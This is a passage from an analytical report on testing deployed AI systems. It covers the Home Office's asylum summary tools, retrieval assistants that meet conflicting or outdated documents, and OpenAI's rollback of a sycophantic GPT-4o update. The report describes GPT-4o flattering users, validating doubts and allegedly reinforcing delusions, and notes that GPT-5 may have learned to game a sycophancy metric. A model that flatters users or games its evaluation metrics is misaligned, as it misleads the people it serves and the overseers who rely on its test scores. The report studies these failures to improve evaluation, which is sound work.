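The useful figure is the share of faulty summaries that caseworkers catch. At the rate found in the first review, about 220 of 1,000 cases would have a faulty summary. If caseworkers missed one in eight of these, roughly the share of faulty notes that reviewers missed in the medical dictation research, about 28 cases would go forward with an unnoticed fault. If they missed half, about 110 would. Some of those faults would make no difference to the outcome, but others could lead the Home Office to refuse someone who qualifies for protection.

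The Home Office could use closed cases to test the summaries without putting any claimant at risk. It could prepare summaries with known errors and omissions and give them to caseworkers under their normal time limits. A second group would need to decide the same cases from the transcripts alone, because caseworkers overlook facts in long transcripts too. The test would show how many faults caseworkers catch and whether they do better or worse with the summaries than without them.

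### The call for suspension

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, help the applicants already affected, and commission an independent audit. It also wants the borders inspector to investigate. The Home Office replies that its caseworkers make the decisions and that it monitors the tools. It plans no independent audit because, as Illingworth quotes it, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That reason supports a limited trial more than it supports giving the tools to every caseworker.

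The legal opinion supports the campaigners on a different ground. Caseworkers must consider all the material facts of a claim, and the barristers argue that a generated summary may leave some out. They also object that the Home Office has not explained what "accuracy" meant in the pilot or whether the errors were invented details or poor summarising. Open Rights Group says the opinion found the department's approach likely to be unlawful, partly because claimants can't correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. Doughty Street Chambers, a group of barristers, more cautiously says there is a significant risk that the approach is unlawful. A court could disagree with the opinion, which was written for a campaign group, and claimants who don't know about the summaries will struggle to bring a case.

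The barristers also assessed the tools against the government's AI Playbook, which asks departments to understand a system's limits, keep meaningful human control and be open about its use. Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* reports that the Home Office has since confirmed it did not follow the Playbook's principles, and that it referred to the pilots in its explanation. The Playbook came out after the 2024 pilots but before the rollout of both tools. Neither tool has an entry in the public register of algorithms, although GDS's parent department published one for GOV.UK Chat. The Home Office says it is completing such records retrospectively.

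This evidence does not show that a faulty summary has changed the outcome of a claim. A summary can fail as a "case-orientation aid" without doing damage, and the Home Office is right that 22% of summaries failing does not mean 22% of decisions are wrong. But the failure rate it found would exceed a 10% limit under either stop rule, and its response depends on human checks whose effect it hasn't measured. That is enough to justify pausing the summary tool in its present form. The evidence against the policy search tool is weaker because no one has measured its errors, but the Home Office should at least resume testing it.

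The effect of a pause is uncertain. If summaries saved 23 minutes on each of 17,515 monthly cases, a pause would add about 6,700 hours of work a month for caseworkers. The overall figures show no sign of such a saving. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that Open Rights Group found the monthly number of initial decisions after April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staffing and the mix of cases could explain both changes, so they don't show that the tool slowed anyone down.

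The Home Office could also return to the pilot's procedure and have a specialist check each summary before use. This would restore the only conditions under which the department found no harm to decisions, but checking could take more time than the tool saves. Without a summary, caseworkers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript. If a specialist took that long to check a summary, the check would take about three times the 23 minutes the summary saves.

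Page references would be cheaper and would let caseworkers trace a doubtful statement to the transcript. They would not reveal missing facts, since those have no reference. The claimant is best placed to spot omissions. Claimants can already correct the record of their interview, so the Home Office could send them or their lawyers the summary at the same time.

If the department suspends the tools, it will also have to monitor what caseworkers use instead. Inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. In the inspector's survey, 38 of the 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones. The Home Office can log and sample the output of its own tools, which is much harder when a caseworker pastes a transcript into a public chatbot.

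## Testing AI on sources that disagree

Organisations often publish two different answers to the same question, and an AI system may pass on the wrong one. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page on the same site that ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt flew and applied within that period, but the airline refused the refund.

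Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website, and that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't show where the wrong rule came from or whether the chatbot used a language model. But the ruling does suggest that a company will still be liable for its chatbot's wrong answer even if the chatbot links to the right page.

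The UK's Department for Business and Trade traced a similar error to its cause. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a web search for the cost of setting up a charity, in which an AI summary gave fees of £40 by post and £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, registering a company has cost £124 by post and £100 online. The government's main guidance had the right figures, but the AI search used an old, unmaintained GOV.UK page that mentioned the word "charity". Both pages were official, so a rule to trust official sources would not have prevented the error.

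### Kinds of conflict and how to respond

The right response depends on why the documents disagree. These examples come from the policy assistant's document store:

| Kind of conflict | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated against current | Two versions of the leave policy require eight and twelve weeks' notice | Use the version in force; mentioning the old one is optional |
| Authoritative against unofficial | A manager's chat message contradicts the travel policy | Use the policy |
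| Genuine disagreement | Two policies in force differ on training pay, and neither overrides the other | Report both and refer the employee to HR |
| Different scope | The British and Irish offices have different leave rules | Ask which office the employee works in |
| Plain error | One copy of a lifting guide has a limit of 1,200 kg and another has 120 kg | Use the correct copy if the documents show which it is; otherwise decline and pass the question to a safety officer |
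| Documents against training | The notice period in the current policy differs from the usual one the model learned in training | Use the policy |

A response that suits one kind of conflict between sources can be wrong for another. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI answer about how many people have visited the International Space Station. The answer presented 258 and "over 260" as figures from different sources, although 258 was out of date. Reporting both figures would have been right for a real dispute, but here it made a settled fact look uncertain.

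Differences in scope are easy to miss because both documents are correct. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. On some questions, several chatbots presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The search about charities also had a scope problem. A charity does not have to be a company, so even the current £100 fee is the right answer only for charities that choose to be companies.

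Cattan and colleagues reward a combined answer when a question is ambiguous, and leave out clarifying questions to keep their method general. That is reasonable for a search engine, but when an employee needs the notice period for their own office, it is more helpful to ask which office they work in.

### How models handle conflicting documents

How often sources conflict depends on the documents. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other. Company documents may conflict less often. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with 491 real queries, mostly from the logs of Chinese organisations, and ended up with only 27 natural conflicts.

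Earlier experiments mostly covered one kind of conflict. WikiContradict (2024), for example, used passages that Wikipedia's editors had tagged as contradictory. Cattan and colleagues covered several kinds with 458 queries, each with about nine real search results. Two trained annotators classified the conflict in each set of results, and a third expert reviewed their work. The researchers tested six model configurations, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an ordinary prompt, the models responded in the right way to between 59% and 68% of queries. They did worst on genuine disagreements, where the best configuration responded correctly only 36% of the time and often gave a single viewpoint or strongly favoured one.

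Newer models have the same weakness. In one setting of *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 90% when the evidence supported the right answer and 47% when it conflicted. Miao and colleagues tested 13 models on 309 conflicts, 282 of which they constructed. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, recognised 44% of the conflicts, while Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 27% and GPT-4.1 19%. The models also had to meet about eight other requirements per prompt on average, such as format and tone, as is often the case with real workplace prompts.

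**Outdated documents.** An outdated document can also make a model wrong about something it would otherwise get right. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. They first asked each question without documents and kept the questions the model answered correctly. Then they asked those again with a short extract based on the outdated guidance. The extract overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model.

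When Ahmed and colleagues also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the shares rose to 66% and 75%. A company may well give its assistant that instruction, because it keeps the model from replacing company rules with general knowledge. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. These tests show that a strong model offers little protection once the search has returned an outdated document. They don't show how often the failure happens in use, because they supplied an outdated document every time and never a current one.

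Telling the model to rely on its training instead would not solve the problem. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, without giving them documents, on 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which reliable sources give different accounts. The best model recalled all the accounts for only 52% of the questions. A model's training data is also unlikely to include a company's internal rules.

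*Don't Pick a Winner* argues that a model should not always favor documents over its training, or the reverse. One example is AdaCAD, which gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. On questions the model could answer correctly by itself, AdaCAD produced a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong documents, compared with 20% for a model that simply read the same documents.

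*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that just repeating information from the less credible sources could reverse that preference. In the policy assistant's store, three team pages that copied the old notice period might therefore outweigh the one policy that corrects it.

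A model can mention a contradiction and still give dangerous advice. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models misleading documents over a four-turn conversation that ended in a request for a recommendation. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged the contradiction most often, in 51% of cases, but also gave dangerous advice most often, in 67%. Mistral-7B acknowledged it in only 12% and gave dangerous advice in 18%. The models were small and old, and the percentages are unreliable because the automated graders agreed poorly with people and overstated the danger. Human marking still supported the main finding that acknowledging a conflict did not predict safe advice.

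### Why an answer can match its source and still be wrong

Faithfulness tests compare an answer only with the retrieved documents. If the search returns both versions of the leave policy, the answers "eight weeks" and "twelve weeks" each have a supporting document, so both score 100%. If the search returns only the old version, the wrong answer scores 100% and the right one scores zero.

The same gap appears in Cattan and colleagues' results. With the ordinary prompt, the retrieved documents supported between 90% and 99% of the models' factual sentences, but the models handled no more than 68% of the queries appropriately.

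One of their examples is about the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*, which ran from 4 April to 30 May 2017. One search result wrongly gave 30 May as the release date. The model wrote that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May, with a citation for each date. A reviewer who checked each date against its citation would have passed both.

As with Copilot's outdated figure for NATO's membership, a reviewer needs to check whether the cited document was still in force, and whether it applies to the person asking. The passage the model receives often lacks the information needed for either check. For example, a paragraph about notice periods rarely includes the date another policy replaced it.

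### Remedies, their gains and their costs

The Department for Business and Trade cleaned up its online guidance by redirecting the 150 pages that had no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. It redirected them instead of adding a warning banner because people in its user research had skipped such banners and it wanted to keep AI systems from using the pages. It is also testing a plan to review some regulatory guidance at least every six months.

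This audit would miss an outdated page that people still visit. Di Tunno also told a reader, in a written reply, that AI systems had taken figures from old press releases after the main guidance had changed. GOV.UK Chat uses only the site's own guidance, which excludes unofficial sources but not outdated official pages.

**A system can check documents as they arrive.** *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that compares each new passage with those already stored and can withhold it if they conflict. The system processes uploads one at a time because two contradictory documents uploaded together might otherwise both pass. It checks again when someone asks a question, but this second check only adds a warning.

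A check like this would have flagged the thirty revised policies that HR uploaded to the policy assistant in the ninth week. But the new document is usually correct, and while the system withholds it, the assistant keeps giving the old rule. The company should therefore suspend answers on the subject until the policy's owner decides which version applies.

To handle outdated policies, a search needs each document labelled with its authority as well as its date. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a test that a newest-first rule would fail. It covers 60 workplace topics, such as parental leave and expense limits, with four versions of each policy. Some topics also have a wrong rumour from the chat service Slack that is only a few days old, so the rule would rank it above the correct policy.

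Dates also have a limited effect once a document reaches the model. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same guidance with the question dated either before or after the guidance expired. With dates alone, the answers changed only modestly. If the prompt also specified when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

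For the policy assistant, a label such as "In force 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2026; replaced by version 4" is therefore much more useful than "Published 1 March 2025". The search software can then choose documents in this order:

1. Remove documents that do not cover the employee's office or job.
2. Remove documents that are no longer in force.
3. Put HR policies above team guides, and team guides above chat messages.
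4. If two documents of the same rank still disagree, show both and refer the employee to HR.

The main difficulty is keeping the labels accurate. Ahmed and colleagues tested a simpler method that ranked documents by relevance and date. It reduced by 4.6 to 10 percentage points the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned. The gains were small without dates, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top of the ranking.

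**Identify the conflict before answering.** Cattan and colleagues also tried a two-step method. The model first classified the conflict, then wrote its answer with that classification in the prompt. On average, this raised the share of suitable responses by nine points, at the cost of an extra model call for each question. The researchers also supplied the correct classification to see how much a perfect first step would help. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, the shares of suitable responses were:

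| Kind of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Model classifies first | Correct kind supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Different but compatible answers | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated or false information | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Genuine disagreement | 36% | 73% | 88% |

Almost all the improvement came from genuine disagreements. For outdated or false information, the two-point gain was about one query. A company whose main problem is old policies would therefore gain more from accurate labels than from this extra step.

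The system can also apply a different rule to each kind of conflict. For factual contradictions, *ConflictRAG* (2026) scores each source on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. According to the paper, the consistency score may favour an incorrect majority, the same weakness that Schuster and colleagues found in models.

An easier option is to put a rule in the prompt, such as "if the audit and management reports conflict, cite both". Miao and colleagues found that all 13 models recognised more conflicts when the prompt had an explicit rule for handling evidence. They did not assign the rules at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of question that had rules.

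*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called MADAM-RAG. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers using only that document. Another model call compares the answers and writes a summary. Each copy then receives the summary and may revise its answer, for up to three rounds. This prevents the system from overlooking an answer that appears in a single document when more documents support a different one.

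Wang and colleagues tested how AI systems handle conflicting sources using RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous queries with an average of 5.5 documents each. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth has different correct answers for the basketball player and the professor. Some documents were irrelevant, and in others the researchers had replaced the correct answer with a false one. A response scored a point only if it included every correct answer and no false ones.

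| Model | All documents in one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The gains were larger on a different test where each question had only one correct answer, with Llama's score rising from 27% to 43%. But with an average of 5.5 documents, three rounds take about 20 model calls instead of one, which is a lot of computation for the small gains on RAMDocs. The method also seems a poor fit for outdated policies, because a copy of the model that is given only the old policy has no evidence that a new one exists. It is better suited to rare, important questions on which several reports may legitimately disagree.

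### Planting contradictions in a document store

Published results can't show how well a particular company's assistant will handle conflicting sources, because its documents, search and instructions differ from those tested. The company can find out by planting contradictions in a copy of its document store, not in the live one, where employees might act on the false rules.

Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, for an imaginary technology company with about 500,000 documents. They generated near-copies of some documents with particular facts changed, sometimes in a different form, such as a chat message instead of a file. They recorded each pair and used the pairs to write questions. Only 20 of the 500 questions involved conflicts, so a company testing its own system would need to write more.

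For the policy assistant, the team could prepare the test as follows:

1. Take a real policy and write a second document that changes one fact. Vary which document is newer, which has the higher rank and how many copies there are, so that the assistant can't pass by always choosing the newest or the most common answer.
2. Write a question that depends on the changed fact.
3. Before running the test, have HR write down the expected response: use one document, report both, ask a question, or decline and pass the question on.
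4. List the facts that a correct answer must contain, and any statement that would show the assistant had used the wrong document.
5. Add questions without a conflict, to catch an assistant that warns about disagreements that do not exist.
6. Record which documents the search returned. If it returned only one of the pair, the model had no contradiction to notice and the fault lies in the search or the labels.

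Two HR specialists then mark separately whether the answer is correct and whether it discloses the disagreement. An answer is wrong if it follows a document that does not govern the case, or if it picks one side when neither document overrides the other. To count as disclosure, the answer itself must tell the employee that the documents disagree. A link to the other document is not enough, since Air Canada's chatbot provided one and still misled a customer.

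Keyword searches are an unreliable way to judge whether a model has disclosed a contradiction. Yu and colleagues counted words that suggested disclosure, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the matches.

Suppose the team runs 200 questions with planted conflicts and gets these results:

| | Disagreement disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 96 | 58 |
| Wrong answer | 16 | 30 |

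The assistant is right in 77% of the 200 cases and discloses the disagreement in 56%. These totals don't show how often it gives a wrong answer without disclosing the disagreement, which could be anywhere from 0 to 46 cases. Here it is 30, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 21%. These are the most harmful results because the employee has no reason to check them. The 58 right answers without disclosure do little harm, since an employee who gets the current rule rarely needs to hear about the old one.

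The team should also sort the 30 by type of conflict. If 18 of them involve a recent chat message that contradicts a policy, the search is probably giving too much weight to how recent a document is, and ranking the documents should help. The team should then retest with new planted pairs.

As a stop criterion, the company could require the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate of silent wrong choices to be below 5%. With 200 planted conflicts, four or more silent wrong choices would block a release. This rule is strict enough that an assistant with a true rate of 1% would still fail about one test in seven. The company could reduce such false alarms by planting more conflicts.

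The error rate on planted conflicts applies only to questions whose sources disagree, and most real questions involve no conflict. If 5% of the assistant's 5,000 weekly questions involve one, that makes 250 a week. At an error rate of 15%, about 38 employees a week would get a wrong answer with no warning. At the 5% limit on the error rate, about 12 would.

After launch, the weekly check of 200 random answers would include only about ten conflicts. The company could add a second weekly sample of 100 answers where the search returned conflicting documents, and set a limit of eight silent wrong choices. If the true rate is 3%, the sample would reach that limit by chance about once in two years. If the rate rises to 10%, it would reach the limit in about four weeks out of five. Software would have to find these conflicts first and could miss some, so HR should also review some of the questions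 it did not flag.

When the check reaches the limit, the company can keep the assistant running but stop it from choosing between documents that disagree. The assistant would instead show both documents with their dates and refer the employee to HR. About 250 employees a week would then have to wait for a person to answer, while the other 4,750 could keep using the assistant as before.

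## OpenAI's GPT-4o update: when test results and expert testers disagreed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Automated tests and user trials had favoured the update, but some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

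Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

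Sycophancy is hard to detect because the person best placed to report it may enjoy it. A sycophantic answer can also pass a fact-check. For example, a model might tell a user that their idea for a café has some potential, which is true of almost any café. Testers can detect the sycophancy by comparing that answer with what the model tells someone who has no stake in the idea.

### How training made the model more agreeable

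OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals (for example, whether they are correct, safe and popular with users), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

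Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes like these can still cause harm in combination. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.4 and 0.9. The frank answer has the higher combined score as long as user ratings carry less than about 29% of the total weight. Two changes that each shift 15% of the weight to user ratings would each pass if tested alone, but together they shift 30%, which is enough to make training favour the flattering answer.

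### What the checks showed before release

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the combined model:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
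| A/B test, which compares two versions on live users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage in a small group | Users liked the update |
| Hands-on testing, or "vibe checks" | Experts' judgement after long conversations with the model | Some felt it was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged it. The company was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

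The sources disagree about how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion happened outside the formal tests. If so, the testers had identified a specific fault that OpenAI could have measured before launch.

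OpenAI decided that users' positive response outweighed the testers' subjective concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return each day, which had become an important measure of success at the company. But people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they depend on it. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Those problems may have led to the heavy use instead of resulting from it, but either way a rise in daily use is weak evidence that an update is good for people.

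### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. The company watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

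Five days is a fast response for a service of that size. The rollback removed the worst version, but the one OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI kept it because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

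### The promised changes and later evidence

In its two accounts OpenAI promised better training methods, more choice of personality, an optional early-testing phase and more weight for hands-on testing. Three other promises concern how it would measure, block and document behaviour:

| Promise | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before deployment | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
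| Block a launch over behaviour, even if only testers' judgement is against it | Hard to check, because a blocked launch usually leaves no public trace |
| Explain the known limitations of small updates | OpenAI reported several declines in test scores when it updated ChatGPT in August 2026 |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy in offline tests and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to score well on that particular measure. The live results are better evidence because they come from real conversations, although they don't show how common sycophancy was before or after the fall. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026),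 the system card for the August 2026 update, has no section on sycophancy, though it does report on emotional reliance.

Commercial pressure to make models agreeable also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

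The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of them died. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen lawsuits to become 50 or more. One concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback. The complaints allege that GPT-4o reinforced his belief that family and friends were trying to kill him, according to Daily Journal. In October 2026 eight US states sued, alleging that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and that it reinforced users' delusions, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The allegations are unproven,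 and the suits mostly concern longer periods than the five days of the April update, but they allege the same failure in versions that OpenAI kept in service.

### A rule with three outcomes

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a formal rule for accepting updates. Lonkar wrote it for agents that modify themselves, but a company can apply it to its own updates. Before testing, the company fixes three sets of conditions:

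- At least one main objective must improve by a meaningful amount, δ.
- No protected capability may get worse by more than a tolerance, ε.
- The update must pass every mandatory check, such as a limit on what data it can access.

For each measure, let *L* be the lower confidence limit for the change in score. The statistical part of the rule is then

*L* ≥ δ for at least one main objective, and *L* ≥ −ε for every protected capability.

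Suppose a company protects frankness, which it measures as the share of bad ideas that the model criticises, and tolerates a loss of one percentage point. If the update meets all the other conditions, the frankness result decides the outcome:

| Change in frankness, with its confidence interval | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 points (−0.6 to +0.6) | Accept |
| −0.5 points (−2 to +1) | Inconclusive, because the loss may be more than one point |
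| −5 points (−7 to −3) | Reject |

The company keeps the old version unless the outcome is "accept". Lonkar still recommends recording whether a failed update was rejected or inconclusive, because an inconclusive update may only need a larger test, while a rejected one needs to change.

Protected capabilities are compared with a fixed reference version so that they don't decline gradually over successive updates, while main objectives are compared with the version in use. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. If each update were allowed to score one point lower on frankness than the version before it, the fifth could score five points below the original without any update breaking the limit.

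The rule also corrects for graders that overrate updates. In one of Lonkar's simulations, harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the grader overrated them by 0.25. A rule that used the grader's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, each with ten candidate updates. Lonkar's rule, which measures how much the grader overrates each update and subtracts that amount, accepted no harmful updates. But when the sample used for that measurement was unrepresentative, the rule accepted harmful updates in every campaign.

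User ratings overstate the quality of a flattering model, so this correction applies directly to GPT-4o. It also requires a lot of data. Lonkar's conservative method needs about 84,600 observations per measure to accept an update that beats its threshold by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company can collect that many user ratings but would struggle to collect as many expert judgements. Lonkar has tested the rule only in simulations.

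### Why repeated checking lets bad updates through

The more useless updates a company tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent candidates passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. OpenAI created many candidates for the April update, narrowed them to a handful and tested those on users. A candidate chosen this way tends to look better than it is, because lucky results make it more likely to be chosen.

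Checking a single candidate repeatedly has a similar effect. If an update makes no difference, one planned test has a 5% chance of finding a "significant" difference. A team that checks up to ten times as the data come in, stopping at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of finding one. Early results vary widely, so the team can stop at a chance difference that would have disappeared with more data.

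The sampling plan can allow for this. Lonkar divides a total error budget, such as 5%, among successive candidates, giving the *j*th a share proportional to 1/*j*². The first gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%, and the total never exceeds 5% however many candidates follow. Each candidate needs fresh data, and the count cannot restart after a rejection. For repeated checks of one candidate, the team can fix the number of checks in advance and set a stricter threshold for each. With ten checks, a threshold of 0.5% per check keeps the overall chance of a false result at or below 5%.

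### Applying the rule to GPT-4o

The April update would probably have met the condition for improvement, at least if OpenAI had taken user ratings at face value, and it had passed the existing safety checks. The rule would therefore have accepted the update unless sycophancy was on the list of protected capabilities. In that case, the result would have been inconclusive because OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, and OpenAI would have kept the old version.

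OpenAI had good reason to include a test for sycophancy, since the Model Spec already discouraged it. A company can reduce such gaps by going through its written rules and either giving each one a test or marking it "unmeasured". This would not help with a fault that nobody has thought of, and Lonkar acknowledges that no finite set of measures can protect capabilities it leaves out.

An A/B test, like the policy assistant's weekly check, is a poor way to detect rare, severe harm. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about seven people in a test with 10,000 users. Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for such outcomes.

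A limited release is a useful second defence against faults that the tests miss. If OpenAI had given the update to 5% of users for a week, about 25 million people would have received it instead of 500 million. The company would also have had to read their complaints rather than rely on ratings, because the small group in the A/B test had rated the update well.

### Resolving a conflict between tests

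The formal rule has no obvious place for a tester's feeling that a model is off. An assurance team that has favourable numbers and worried experts could take these steps:

1. **Check whether the measures concern the same thing.** The A/B test measured whether users liked the answers, while the testers judged whether the model behaved well. Both results could be right, because people often like flattery. Averaging them would make no sense.
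2. **Weigh independence and sample size.** OpenAI had trained the update on thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings in the A/B test, so the favourable result was partly the training target measured again. More users would have made that result more precise without making it more relevant. The testers were few, and people who discuss a model together do not give independent opinions, so each should write down a verdict before talking to the others.
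3. **Run the test that separates the explanations.** The testers might simply have disliked a new style, or the model might have become too agreeable. To find out, the team could write 200 prompts in which users present a bad idea as their own, and have both versions answer them. Markers who do not know which version wrote which answer then count the endorsements. If the old version endorses 20 ideas and the new one 50, the increase is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 22. At two minutes per answer, two markers would need about 27 hours in total.
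4. **Keep the old version in the meantime.** For GPT-4o, this would have delayed some improvements by a few days. If an update also fixes something urgent, such as a security flaw, the team should release that fix separately.

OpenAI's test results conflicted again in August 2026. In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's self-harm policy rose from 3.3% with the June version of ChatGPT to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol. But experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI released the update and promised to investigate the difference.

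This decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025, because OpenAI checked for harmful replies as well as popularity in the live experiment. The update also cut factual errors by roughly 60% on difficult prompts, so delaying it would have left users with more of those errors. But the two results may both be right if the model does worse only in long, difficult conversations, which are rare in ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 were of that kind, an experiment with 100,000 conversations on each version would include about 100 of them per version, and a rise from 3 harmful conversations to 10 could still be due to chance. OpenAI could have compared the two versions on a larger set of such conversations before release, or kept the June version for conversations about self-harm while it investigated.

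### Could vague unease block every release?

Almost every update will bother someone, so a company that stops whenever a tester is uneasy may never release anything. Suppose eight testers examine each update, and each tester has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound one. If one objection stops a release, the company will hold back 57% of its sound updates. If it requires at least three independent objections, it will hold back only 4%. With the three-objection rule, it would still hold back 86% of updates with a fault that each tester has a 50% chance of noticing.

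An objection from testers should also delay the release long enough for a test, but not block it permanently. The company could hold the update for five working days while the testers collect examples and turn their concern into something measurable, such as "it praises bad plans". If the test shows that any decline is within the agreed tolerance, the release goes ahead. If nobody can say what would count as evidence, a named manager decides and records the reasons. The company can later compare those records with what happened after release to learn how often the testers had noticed a real fault.

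OpenAI has committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, but it did not specify how many testers must object or how long a block lasts. Without those details, managers under pressure to release could dismiss the next warning as easily as they did in April 2025.

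## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a pilot that ended in withdrawal

Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) was an AI system that scored applications for welfare benefits in Amsterdam and flagged some for investigation. The city withdrew it in November 2023 after one live pilot, although the team running it wanted another year.

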